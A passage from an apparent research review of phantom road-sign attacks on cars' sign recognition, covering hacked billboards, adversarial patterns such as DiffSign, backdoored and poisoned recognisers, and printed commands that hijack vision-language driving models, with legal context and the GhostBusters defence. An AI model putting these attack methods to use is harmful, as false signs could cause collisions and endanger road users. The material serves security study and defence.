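The clearest recent example of a break-in upstream of individual billboards came on 29 October 2026, when a large screen over the 26th of July Corridor, a busy highway near Cairo, began to show pornography. International Business Times UK's *Advertisement Billboard Reportedly Hacked To Display Porn Video on a Highway* quotes Egypt's Interior Ministry as saying that attackers had broken into the website of an international firm that distributes content to the operator's screens, and that the same footage had appeared simultaneously in several other countries. Officials in Kluang, Malaysia, shut down all their public screens after eight of them showed obscene material. Spider's Web's *Zamiast reklam wyświetlali skandaliczne filmy. Skompromitowali cyfrowe billboardy* (2026) reports that a Brazilian operator confirmed an attack on its screen in Campo Maior.

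A group calling itself Leakers$ claimed responsibility. It said it had attacked the software that sends content to LED screens, and had found thousands of vulnerable systems in about two hours of automated scanning. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and Egypt has not published a technical account. It is also unclear how many of the incidents have the same cause.

If the ministry is right, the case supports the most worrying part of the threat model, in which one break-in at a shared supplier changes pictures beside roads in several countries. The number of screens an attacker could reach would still depend on how many of an operator's screens the supplier serves. The Egyptian operator, Al Arabia United, had 1,926 advertising installations at the end of 2025, 239 of them digital, according to HuffPost Greece's *Χάκερ έβαλαν πορνό σε γιγαντοοθόνες δρόμων* (2026). However, the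 company reported unauthorised access to only one screen.

The MagicINFO case is much better documented technically but less closely connected to roads. In August 2024, Samsung disclosed a flaw in the server software that let outsiders place files on the server and run their own code. Attacks began in early May 2025, shortly after security researchers published a working demonstration. Arctic Wolf's *Follow-Up* (2025) warned that the version Samsung had recommended as fixed was still open to attack, and advised customers to take their servers off the public internet. Samsung then fixed a second flaw that had let attackers bypass the first fix.

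Estimates of how many servers were exposed differ widely. Arctic Wolf told Help Net Security of nearly 5,000 in early May, while Censys' *May 30 Advisory* (2025) counted 1,101 at the end of the month. The counts come from different scanning services, so the lower number doesn't show that operators had secured their servers. Of the 116 servers whose software version Censys could read, 58 were running a vulnerable one. NIST's *CVE-2024-7399* records that the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the first flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in April 2026, and attempts against decoy servers continued until at least 25 September 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-7399*.

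Attackers took over MagicINFO servers, which control what digital signs show, and added them to Mirai, a network of hijacked computers that criminals typically use to flood websites with traffic. They apparently left the pictures on the screens alone, and Arctic Wolf said in May 2025 that there was no confirmed public evidence of anyone targeting the displays. The case shows that signage servers can be easy to take over, but MagicINFO screens are often in shops, restaurants and stations, so it doesn't show that roadside billboards run on the vulnerable servers.

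An operator can also leave the equipment at the billboard itself exposed. In August 2024, somebody replaced the jackpot figures on at least seven Oregon Lottery billboards with an animation of two cats hugging. Haynes (2024), in *If Only Every Digital Signage Hack Put Fluffy Cat Animations*, reports that the lottery and the billboard operator both blamed the display maker, Daktronics, which in turn blamed hardware that anyone could reach over the internet. Such a disagreement slows repairs, because each company can reasonably expect another to make them. Two months later, hackers replaced booked advertisements on several highway billboards around Chicago with antisemitic messages (Haynes, 2024, *Chicago Highway Billboards Hacked; Ads Swapped For Anti-Semitic Messages*).

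None of these reports mentions a false road sign or a car that reacted to the screen. They are also a biased sample, because the attackers wanted an audience and the public noticed at once. Even so, doctored political pictures stayed up for six or seven hours on a billboard in Lakewood, Washington, in the autumn of 2025, according to a witness in *LED billboard in Lakewood displays bizarre political memes, police blame hack*. Police believe the billboard was hacked. A stop sign shown for half a second at a time in the corner of a hamburger advertisement would give passers-by much less reason to call the operator.

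### Print and screens compared

| | Printed advertisement | Digital billboard |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until someone takes the print down | From a fraction of a second to as long as the attacker keeps access |
| Reach | Every copy in the print run | One screen, or many on a shared platform |
| Timing | The advertiser and the bus routes decide | The attacker decides |
| Reversibility | Someone has to remove each copy | The attacker or the operator can remove it remotely |
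| Evidence | The print itself | Files and records on computers, and video from passing cars |

The screen seems better for the attacker on most of these points, but a brief phantom reaches fewer cars than a printed sign. Suppose a half-second phantom appears once in a one-minute loop of advertisements, and each passing car can read the screen for three seconds. Only about one car in 24 would be able to read the screen for the phantom's full half-second, whereas a printed sign is there for every car. The attacker could show the phantom more often or for longer, which would also defeat a rule that ignores very brief signs, but people would then have more chance to see it. To target a particular car, the attacker would need to know when it was passing.

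Operators can quickly undo an attack on a screen once they know about it. Wide Format Image's *Brisbane hackers target goa outdoor digital billboard* reports that when pornography appeared on a Brisbane billboard in 2022, the operator removed it within minutes of hearing about it. But an attacker can also restore the original advertisement before anyone investigates.

Nassi and colleagues claim that phantom attacks leave no evidence at the scene. An investigator at the roadside would indeed find an ordinary billboard showing an ordinary advertisement. But the attacker might still be traceable, because the altered file has to pass through a server or a player, which may keep records of what it received and showed. An intruder with enough control could delete those records. After somebody played a pornographic film on a Jakarta billboard in 2016, police arrested a 24-year-old IT analyst on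 suspicion of accessing the advertising system, according to International Business Times UK. Drivers had watched that film for several minutes. A split-second phantom would be harder to investigate, because someone would first have to suspect the billboard and then match the moment the car braked to what the player was showing.

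## Patterns that only the machine reads as a sign

Anyone looking at the right spot at the right moment could have seen the number in the lottery advertisement or the stop sign on the McDonald's screen. An adversarial pattern can go unnoticed in plain view for weeks, because a person looking straight at it sees a logo, a cartoon or some graffiti while the car's detector classifies it as a road sign.

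### How an adversarial pattern works

A classifier scores a picture against every label on its list and picks the highest-scoring label. Small changes to the picture shift these scores. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which changes raise the score for "stop sign" and keep making them until that label scores highest, while keeping the picture close to what they want people to see.

A pattern tuned for a single view usually fails on the road, where the camera sees it at many sizes and angles and in changing light. Researchers therefore tune patterns over many simulated views at once. The danger to real cars depends mostly on transfer, which is how well a pattern made on a public model works on a carmaker's model. Transfer varies a great deal.

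Much of the early work altered real road signs. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) instead altered pictures that were not road signs, such as company logos and blank discs. A sign classifier is trained only on signs but returns a label for any picture it receives. An ordinary logo does little harm because its label has low confidence and changes from frame to frame as the car moves, so the system can discard it. The altered logos kept the same label through 100 simulated changes of view, with nearly the confidence of genuine signs. Any printed surface beside a road could therefore carry a false sign.

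The team altered seven logos to imitate 20 signs each. In simulation, the system gave 86 per cent of the altered logos the intended label. For the road test, the team chose two logos and two discs that had done well in simulation, printed them as 30-inch posters, and drove past them at about 16 km/h with a camera behind the windscreen. The system gave the logos the intended label in 52.5 per cent of the frames in which it found a sign, and the discs in 96.5 per cent.

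They then ran the same videos through a second classifier that they had not used to make the patterns. The best disc still succeeded in 97.7 per cent of frames and the best logo in 32.7 per cent. These figures overstate how well a typical pattern transfers, because on the computer only 14 per cent of all the logos and 3 per cent of all the discs had fooled the second classifier. But an attacker needs only one pattern that transfers, and could buy or rent the target car to find it. Both classifiers were the researchers' own and had learned from the same pictures, so the test provides little evidence about commercial cars. The published attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars in 2024 mostly transferred poorly.

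### DiffSign

A newer attack, DiffSign, does seem to carry over. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. It uses a text-to-image model, a program that draws a picture from a written description. An attacker might describe a sign with a ghost painted on it, and feedback from a public detector steers the drawing until the detector labels it a stop sign. The steering changes whole shapes in the picture, whereas older methods adjust separate pixels and leave coloured noise that people notice. Making a pattern takes about 27 minutes on one graphics card, so computing power is not much of an obstacle.

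Without the feedback, the drawings fooled the detector in less than 1 per cent of digital tests, so they aren't simply lookalikes. The speed limit patterns also rely partly on resemblance to the real sign. A 5 km/h limit sign drawn from a description alone succeeded in 14.6 per cent of tests, against 82.5 per cent when the researchers started from a picture of the real sign and replaced the number with something else, such as a robot.

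For the outdoor tests, Ma and colleagues printed the patterns as 60 cm posters and filmed them from up to 30 metres away and from several angles. The camera had the same settings as those in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The detector reported the intended sign in 83.3 per cent of video frames on average, with large differences between the two main signs:

| Intended sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
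|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues argue that, despite the weak night result, the attack could succeed completely against a commercial car, because a car that keeps a detected sign in memory doesn't need to recognise it in every frame. This is plausible, but the night tests used a public detector, and nobody drove a commercial car past the posters in the dark.

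The stop sign pattern also transferred well between public detectors. The researchers made it with YOLO v5, and six other detectors recognised it in 64 to 100 per cent of frames on a sunny day. In a separate digital comparison across eight detectors, DiffSign had an average success rate of 82.7 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a pixel-based attack from 2019 and 15.3 per cent for an earlier text-to-image attack that did not use a detector's feedback in this way. The pixel-based attack succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time against the detector its makers used, but no more than about 20 per cent of the time against any of the other seven.

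The most important test used two production cars from leading brands, which the paper does not name. The researchers tried to make the cars display a 5 km/h limit and, on one of them, a "children crossing" warning. They placed the poster straight ahead of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times for each arrangement, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. After each pass they moved the car away and made sure it had cleared the sign from its memory. The false sign appeared in 97 per cent of passes.

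This result is hard to dismiss as a beginner's mistake, because two of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 study that found poor transfer to commercial cars, and they followed its testing procedure. Still, the 97 per cent figure probably rests on a few dozen passes, since one failure in 30 would round to it, and all the passes took place on a sunny afternoon. The researchers also report no control run with an untuned drawing of the same kind. This matters most for the speed limit, since a commercial recogniser might accept a drawing that fairly closely resembles the genuine sign without any tuning. The stop sign pattern has not been tested on a production car, partly because one of the two cars does not recognise stop signs.

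The effect of a stop sign pattern on a car is known only from simulation. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approaching the DiffSign pattern stopped in all ten runs, while three earlier patterns never stopped it. With so few runs, a pattern that stopped the car 80 per cent of the time would still score ten out of ten about one time in nine, but the gap between ten and zero is too large to be luck. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to range. In their outdoor videos, the detector recognised DiffSign from 30 metres and the 2019 pattern only from about 15. A pattern that works only at close range can score well on individual frames and still leave the car too little time to respond.

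### How well the disguise works

Ma and colleagues suggest that their patterns would pass for advertising logos or street art on billboards, clothing or the backs of vehicles. In their survey of 121 people, only 21 per cent saw the intended sign in a DiffSign pattern, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine sign. The share who thought the image was likely to appear in daily life was 41 per cent, higher than the 12 to 18 per cent for three earlier kinds of pattern but still a minority.

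How much this matters depends on who is looking. A driver has a second or two to look and little reason to care about a strange cartoon on a bus. A client checking a proof would probably notice a panda that nobody had asked for, whether or not pandas appear in daily life. In that respect, the pattern is less useful to an attacker at a printing house than the lottery advertisement, where the change was a single digit. The study showed people the patterns alone, and nobody seems to have tested one inside a finished advertisement, where other artwork might hide it from people but also interfere with detection.

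In another experiment, the researchers made stop sign patterns with one feature of the real sign missing, then tested them on a detector and on 100 people:

| Feature removed | People who saw a stop sign | Images the detector labelled a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

People depend most on the text. Removing the word "STOP" reduced the attack's success less than any other change and hid the sign from four in five people. The detector depended more on shape and colour. The paper's conclusion about shape and colour is right, but it wrongly describes removing them as increasing the attack's success. Its table gives lower success for those two removals than for removing the text.

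The evidence for colour is weaker than the evidence for shape. The detector scored 69 per cent with colour removed and 71 per cent with the pattern removed, but with only three images for each version, the difference means very little. Colour made no difference to the Mobileye device described earlier, which rejected every wrong shape. The two results agree on shape, but colour may matter to one recogniser and not to another, so it would be unwise for a defence to assume either. A reviewer who checks an advertisement for the word "STOP" would be looking for the feature that the detector depends on least.

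### Pictures that change with the viewing angle

An attacker might also show the driver and the camera different pictures. Sitawarin and colleagues did this in 2018 with lenticular printing, the ridged plastic used on postcards that change as you tilt them. One of their prints changed from a 60 km/h limit to a "no passing" sign. The attack needs no tuning, because the classifier correctly labels whatever is visible from its position.

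They photographed the prints indoors with a phone from 1.9 metres away. With the plastic they used, the driver's line of sight and the camera's have to differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees, which is very hard to arrange in a car. If the camera is a metre from the driver's eyes, the two views differ by at least 12.5 degrees only within about 4.5 metres of the sign, and at 20 metres they differ by less than 3 degrees. At the distances where a car normally reads signs, the driver and the camera would see the same picture.

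In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) use anamorphic art, a stretched picture on the ground that looks three-dimensional from one position. They describe it as the first attack of this kind to depend on perspective, although the lenticular prints came seven years earlier. The picture shows a vehicle, so the attack creates a false obstacle, not a false road sign. The attacker would also have to paint the picture on the road or lay it there. An advertisement could in principle contain a distorted sign that looks right only from the road, but *PHANTOM* does not test this.

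All the tests took place in simulation. Shuvo and Hossain chose the picture's proportions with an old detector, YOLOv2, then tested it on four others in CARLA at 20 to 50 mph. The illusion began to work within about 10 metres, and in good conditions it succeeded in every sampled frame once the car was 7 metres away. On a scale where 1 would mean success at every distance from 3 to 9 metres, it scored 0.71 in sunshine or under cloud, 0.63 at night and 0.56 in rain. Scores varied more between detectors, from 0.71 for Faster R-CNN down to 0.27 for RetinaNet.

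The short range weakens the attack more than Shuvo and Hossain acknowledge. They argue that the car has too little time for a safe manoeuvre and must brake hard. At 50 mph, however, a car travels from 9 metres to 3 metres from the picture in 0.27 seconds, and in the projector tests a false stop sign had to last 0.42 seconds before the Tesla reliably detected it. A fast car might therefore drive over the picture before reacting. The attack seems more likely to work at 20 mph, when the car takes about two-thirds of a second to cover the same distance, but hard braking is less dangerous at that speed.

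They also simulated the effect on cars that exchange warnings by radio. Cars that braked for the illusion sent emergency messages, which congested the network. This raised the peak age of safety information from 170 milliseconds to 287 with 60 vehicles, and to 321 with 120. The simulation assumes that other cars accept a warning based on one car's camera.

### Tampering with the recogniser

An attacker can also compromise the model before it reaches the car, so that it classifies an ordinary-looking mark as a sign. This supply-chain attack targets the car's software supplier instead of the printer or billboard operator.

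Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that a model learns during training and applies only when a chosen trigger appears. The trigger was a red heart in fluorescent ink, invisible until lit with ultraviolet light. They trained models for three effects: missing a real sign, mistaking a real sign for a stop sign, and reporting a stop sign where there was only a blank white board. In one example, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers in words, described a white sign with a heart on it as a stop sign and advised the vehicle to stop.

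The blank-board attack succeeded in 94 to 99 per cent of tests on two detectors and two vision-language models. The two detectors lost on average only 0.14 per cent of their accuracy on clean signs, so a buyer who tested one on ordinary photographs would find nothing wrong. But the test conditions favoured the attack. An iPhone took the pictures from 5 metres away, with a 120-watt lamp at the same distance and a light level of 1,000 lux. Ma and colleagues measured about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day, when fluorescent ink would be harder to see. The success rate also fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres away.

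The bigger obstacle is access to the model's training. Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training process and uploads the finished model to a public platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face. A carmaker or supplier would then have to build its sign reader on that model. There seems to be no public evidence of this happening with a production car. If it did happen, it would make the attacks on advertising harder to detect, because the attacker could choose a trigger common in advertisements, such as a small red heart, that a proofreader would have no reason to object to. But a common trigger would also activate the backdoor by accident, which might expose it.

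Poisoned training data can do cruder damage. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) tests error-minimising poisoning, which adds faint noise to the training pictures, with a different noise for each type of sign. The model learns to recognise the noise instead of the sign, so it does very well in training but fails on the road, where there is no noise. Accuracy fell from 99.9 to 10.6 per cent on a German collection of 43 types of sign, and from 98.6 to 25.2 per cent on a Chinese collection.

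This attack only degrades recognition. A genuine sign may receive the wrong label, but the attacker doesn't choose which, and the method doesn't make an advertisement look like a sign. The attack would also be hard to hide, because a developer who tested the finished model on a few hundred clean photographs would see at once that it was useless. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues left just 5 per cent of the training pictures clean, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. Backdoors need much less control of the data. On one of the vision-language models in the FIGhost tests, the attack success rate exceeded 79 per cent when slightly more than 4 per cent of the training examples carried the backdoor.

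Hapuarachchi and colleagues also found two remedies. A small model trained to spot the poisoned pictures correctly identified over 99 per cent of them, and retraining on versions with altered colours brought accuracy on the German signs back to at least 96 per cent. Both worked against a known type of noise, so we can't infer much about how they would perform against a backdoor whose trigger is a large, ordinary shape.

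### Driving models that follow printed text

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models to decide what the car should do. These models can read a sentence on a poster and may follow it as an instruction. The text need not look like a road sign to people or to the model, so it is not strictly a phantom sign, but an attacker could put it in an advertisement in the same way.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with readable printed commands. Plain commands often failed. When somebody held up a sign reading "Proceed" in front of DriveLM, a research driving system, DriveLM still decided to stop for the pedestrians crossing ahead, but it decided to go when the same word was shown in different colours. After an automated search for effective wording and appearance, the attack succeeded in 81.8 per cent of tests on DriveLM and reached a success rate of at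 least 87 per cent on a small real vehicle. It also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. The threat model favours the attacker, who knows the developer's instructions to the model and can try out commands on it beforehand.

This reverses the situation with DiffSign. People depend on the text of a sign and ordinary detectors largely don't, whereas a vision-language model can interpret the text correctly and still be wrong about whether the car should obey it. A proofreader could read the whole attack and would find "Proceed" out of place in a shampoo advertisement, but a slogan that happens to contain a command would be much harder to object to.

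A driving system that refused to follow any text in the scene would also disobey real road signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sign reading "TURN RIGHT", which may direct the car round a roadblock, point to a car park the driver doesn't want, or lead the car off a cliff. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks ranging from editing pictures to controlling robots. The models often made little use of text in the scene, even when they could read it well. Those with better spatial perception tended to follow misleading text more readily than helpful warnings.

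The same researchers built a defence that separates reading the scene from deciding what to do. They report that it kept more than 95 per cent of the helpful instructions and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 per cent. These results are encouraging, but all seven models have newer successors, and much of the testing did not involve roads.

Other attacks on these models do not give them a command. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in the scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long. In traffic, that delay could matter even if the eventual decision is correct. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), printed patches led one small robot car to drive past a stop sign and another to hit a model vehicle. The stop-sign test was a hiding attack, since the patch was on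 the sign itself. Even without a patch, the cars completed only 72 per cent of their runs.

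## From a false reading to what the car does

A detector may label an advertisement a stop sign in one frame and lose it in the next, with no effect on the car. To cause a reaction, the label has to last until the software passes it to the display or the speed control. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the display did not follow the detector frame by frame. A new speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, which makes sense because the limit begins there. In one car, a stop sign stayed on the display from detection until the car had passed it.

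### How long a car remembers a sign

The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. To test the cars' memory, the researchers parked each car on the roof of a parking structure and showed it a genuine sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the place where it had been.

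In all three runs, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, even when it had been in view for only one second. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot where the sign had been, and the stop sign disappeared from the display there. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, never retained them.

Cars with spatial memorisation evidently store a sign's position on the road along with its type. A car following a bus never passes an advertisement on the back of the bus, so a speed limit shown there might never reach the car's display. But if the car assigns the phantom sign to a fixed point on the road, it will pass that point a moment later and display the limit. Nobody seems to have tested this on such a car.

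The shortest time the team tried was one second, so it is unclear whether a split-second phantom would stay in the car's memory. The Tesla that stopped for a stop sign on a television did so after the sign appeared for about half a second, but that test did not show whether the car had stored the sign.

### Why memory helps a phantom

To hide a real sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A phantom has to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments as the car approaches, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The hiding attack then succeeds with probability p^n and the phantom with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten moments, the difference is enormous:

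| Success at each moment | Hiding attack | Phantom |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically 100% |

A phantom that fools the detector one time in ten therefore registers on about two approaches in three. A hiding attack would have to fool the detector about 96 per cent of the time to succeed on as many approaches.

Wang and colleagues use a more general version, in which the success rate can change with distance. They take d as the distance from which the car normally detects the sign, v as its speed, and t as the shortest time it needs to store a sign. They divide the distance into bands, here k of them, and measure the share of frames f_i in which the attack works in each band. Their estimates for the whole system are:

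SysHA = ∏ f_i^(d/(kvt)) for a hiding attack

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_i)^(d/(kvt)) for an appearing attack

The product runs over all k bands. If the success rate is the same in every band, the formulas reduce to the simple ones above, with n = d/(vt).

The result depends heavily on t, which outsiders don't know. A car travelling at 30 mph covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.2 seconds. If it can store a sign in 0.22 seconds, it has ten chances, and the weak phantom registers 65 per cent of the time. If it needs a full second, the figure falls to 21 per cent. The memory tests showed that one second is enough but not whether a shorter time would be, so the researchers averaged their estimates over values of t from 0.05 seconds to one second.

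Assuming independence also probably makes the estimate too high. Successive frames show the same picture in the same light from nearly the same place, so a phantom that fails at one moment will probably fail at the next. If all ten moments always had the same result, the weak phantom would register 10 per cent of the time. The true figure presumably lies between 10 and 65 per cent.

The researchers applied their formulas to outdoor measurements of a 2019 attack that has a hiding version and an appearing version. On six public detectors that were not used to make it, the hiding version worked in 38.9 per cent of frames, but its estimated success rate against a full system was only 12.4 per cent. The appearing version's estimated success rate against a full system was 64.2 per cent. Nobody observed these system-level rates in a car, and they rest on the same assumption of independence.

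Memory also makes refining a phantom less useful. One refinement to another appearing attack raised the share of successful frames by 22 percentage points, from under 70 per cent to over 80. The attack's estimated success against the whole system rose only from 98.2 to 100 per cent, because the unrefined version already worked at least once on nearly every approach.

A defence has to reject the phantom every time the car could store it. A check that catches 95 per cent of phantoms in single frames would let at least one through about 40 per cent of the time over ten independent frames. A defence tested only on single frames may therefore do much worse in a car that remembers signs.

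### A low success rate for a different attack

Wang and colleagues also report that published attacks on commercial cars succeeded only 6.67 per cent of the time. They tried three attacks, each made with two public detectors, on every type of sign that each car could read. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times. Two combinations, both against stop signs on the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 never did.

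All of these were hiding attacks, with stickers on genuine signs, so the figure is weak evidence about phantom signs. The researchers drove at 5 mph, which gave the cars far more time to detect each sign than they would have in traffic. The extra time makes it harder to hide a real sign, and would make it easier to get a phantom one detected. DiffSign, an appearing attack, worked on two production cars in nearly every pass.

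The researchers suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason for the low figure, but their own results don't fit this well. The one car without spatial memorisation resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while the car that failed had it. One such car is too few to settle the question, but poor transfer of attacks from public detectors to commercial ones may explain more of the result.

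### What European law requires of the sign reader

According to the European Commission, new types of vehicle in the EU have needed intelligent speed assistance since 6 July 2022, and all new vehicles have needed it since 7 July 2024. Sources disagree about whether the requirement covers Britain. According to RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, the system was not mandatory there in 2024, but Awan (2026) includes the UK in the requirement in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*.

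The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets the basic requirements. The system must alert a driver who exceeds the limit, but it must never prevent the driver from exceeding the speed it prompts. The driver must also be able to switch it off, though it comes back on at the next start.

The detailed requirements in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) push carmakers towards accepting unexpected signs. According to its preamble, a real numerical speed limit sign should always take precedence over any other information in the car. The preamble does not bind carmakers, but the approval test has much the same effect. Examiners choose at least three speed limit signs whose positions are not in the car's map. The car needs a clear view of each for at least one second, and must display the limit no later than two seconds after passing it.

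This test makes sense because roadworks often bring temporary limits that no map contains. But phantom signs are also missing from the map, and a carmaker can't defend against them by ignoring every unmapped sign, because the car would fail the test.

Under another provision, examiners in the road test of accuracy over distance may agree to leave out a false reading caused by a stationary sign that did not apply to the road and was displayed "in a very realistic or life-like manner". A convincing speed limit sign on a billboard would seem to qualify, but a lottery number on a moving bus would not, because it isn't stationary. The exemption is understandable in a test of ordinary driving, but it removes some of the incentive to reject the most convincing phantoms.

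The preamble also acknowledges that someone may manipulate a sign, and leaves responsibility with the driver. The law could change, because the Commission plans to evaluate the main regulation in 2027, according to the European road-safety organisation ETSC (2026).

### From a warning to the brakes

The carmaker can choose whether the system warns the driver or controls the speed. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h reads a false 30 km/h sign. If the system warns with a light and a sound, the light must flash within 1.5 seconds. Because the car is more than 30 per cent over the supposed limit, the sound must follow once the car has been speeding for three seconds. To avoid annoying the driver, the sound must last no more than five seconds. Some systems vibrate or stiffen the accelerator pedal instead.

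If the system controls the speed, it must start acting within 1.5 seconds. It reduces engine power, and in cars and vans it may also brake. The European Commission limits the deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, well below that of an emergency stop. At that rate, the car would slow from 50 to 30 km/h in just under two seconds.

The driver can override the intervention by pressing the accelerator harder, and the carmaker is not allowed to require flooring the pedal. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* notes that systems of this kind have been on sale since 2015. After an override, the system stays suspended until, for example, the car slows to the supposed limit or reads an even lower one. An attentive driver can therefore cancel the effect of a false 30 quickly, but first has to realise that the car is wrong.

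A driver using cruise control normally has no foot on the accelerator, so the car may slow noticeably before the driver responds. The rules allow the car either to slow down automatically or to give a visual and audible warning. *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), a survey of more than 13,500 club members for FIA Region I, a federation of motoring clubs, found that 69 per cent of drivers used adaptive cruise control frequently or all the time. Many considered intelligent speed assistance less reliable and used it less often. Drivers may therefore switch off the warning but keep using the function that can change the car's speed. The published figures do not show how many drivers let cruise control adopt limits from signs.

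A false limit above the real one has a less noticeable effect. If a car reads 90 in a 50 zone, it won't warn a driver who is doing 70. The speed control required by the European rules only limits speed, so it can't make the car accelerate by itself, but adaptive cruise control can if it takes its set speed from the sign.

A false limit may also remain after the advertisement is out of view. The car must keep the limit it has read even after the driver turns the car off and on again, unless it can determine the correct limit from other information, such as a map. Without such a correction, a false limit of 30 could remain until the car reads another sign.

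These rules do not cover stop signs, so the limit on deceleration does not apply to a car that brakes for one. The Tesla that stopped for a phantom was using a separate feature. EU law also requires automatic emergency braking, which is designed to respond to obstacles, vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A false stop sign should not trigger it, although a picture of a pedestrian might.

Much less is known about robotaxis. The rules let speed assistance switch off while an automated system controls the speed, so they don't determine how a driverless car should treat a sign. The best-known public example is the Waymo that stopped for a T-shirt. A car should drive on after stopping at a stop sign, but the Waymo waited until the shirt was out of sight. If a robotaxi treated a printed advertisement the same way, it would have no driver to override it and might block the road until its software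 or a remote operator got it moving again.

### How strong the evidence is for each harm

The strongest evidence is for false displays and warnings. The lottery advertisement produced one on an older device, and DiffSign produced them on two production cars. A single false warning does little harm, but drivers who switch the system off because of repeated ones lose the genuine warnings too. Ordinary misreadings, which Thatcham found to be common, probably cause far more of this harm than an attacker could.

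Unwanted changes of speed are plausible but less well documented. Thatcham's warning about harsh braking and acceleration, which Awan also reports, doesn't include a count of incidents. The published tests of phantom speed limits recorded what the car displayed, so they don't show how a production car's speed would have changed. For stop signs, the Tesla test and the owner's video of a car stopping for a billboard provide direct evidence, but both involve the same manufacturer and are several years old.

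There seems to be no public record of a rear-end collision caused by a phantom sign. Simple arithmetic shows when one would be likely. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes exactly as hard as the car in front, the gap between them shrinks by the drop in speed multiplied by 1.5 seconds:

| False reading | Gap lost | Gap at one second's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h to 30 km/h | 8 m | 14 m |
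| 130 km/h to 50 km/h | 33 m | 36 m |
| 50 km/h to a stop | 21 m | 14 m |

A driver one second behind would be safe in the first case and barely safe in the second. In the third, the driver would have to brake harder than the car in front. The danger is therefore greatest with false stop signs and with very low limits on fast roads. A driver who follows too closely could hit the car in front even in the mildest case.

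The lack of recorded collisions caused by phantom signs is only moderately reassuring, because investigators might not recognise one. The EU requires new vehicles to carry a recorder that stores data such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems around the time of a collision, but the list of required data does not mention camera images. An investigator might therefore see that the car had braked but not what it had mistaken for a sign.

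Congestion has the weakest support, because Nassi and colleagues predicted it but nobody has measured it. On a road with one lane in each direction, an attacker would need to slow only one car to hold up everyone behind it. But most drivers would presumably press the accelerator once they saw that the road ahead was clear, and on a wider road the cars behind could overtake. If the phantom is on a bus, the bus already slows the traffic behind it. A lasting jam seems more likely if a robotaxi stops and stays there, or if a fixed billboard makes one car after another brake on a busy road.

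## Checking the picture: context, surface, light and depth

A car could check each sign it detects before storing it or acting on it. The cheapest checks need no new hardware, because they analyse the camera's picture a second time for evidence that the sign is only an image. The best known is GhostBusters, which Nassi and colleagues published in 2020 together with the billboard attack. They designed it to use only the camera. The Tesla they tested also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but it still braked for a projected pedestrian.

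### How GhostBusters works

The team compared hundreds of phantoms with pictures of real objects and listed seven features that might reveal a phantom: its size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, lighting and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a patent application for the system, describes how the software prepares four small pictures once the detector has found a sign and passes each to its own neural network.

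The first picture shows the context. The software crops an area around the sign, about a ninth of the whole frame, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels, and blanks out a square in the middle where the sign was, so the network can use only the surroundings. The second picture shows the surface in a close, full-colour crop of the sign, where bricks or leaves may be visible through a projected image. The third is a brightness map, made by keeping only the highest of the red, green and blue values for each pixel in the same crop.

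The fourth picture represents depth, which a single camera can't measure directly. The software compares two successive frames and calculates the optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each part of the image has moved. As the car drives forward, nearby things shift more than distant ones, so the movement contains information about distance. The software converts the directions and speeds into colours, and the fourth network processes the result like any other image.

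GhostBusters uses a fifth network to make the final decision, rather than counting the four networks' votes of real or phantom. The fifth network takes in the numbers from a layer just before each verdict, which contain more detail than the verdict itself. The four networks disagreed on about 90 per cent of the samples, so how their outputs are combined matters a lot. The researchers chose separate networks because a single one would probably rely on the most obvious clue, which for a projected sign is its brightness, and an attacker would then have only that clue to get past.

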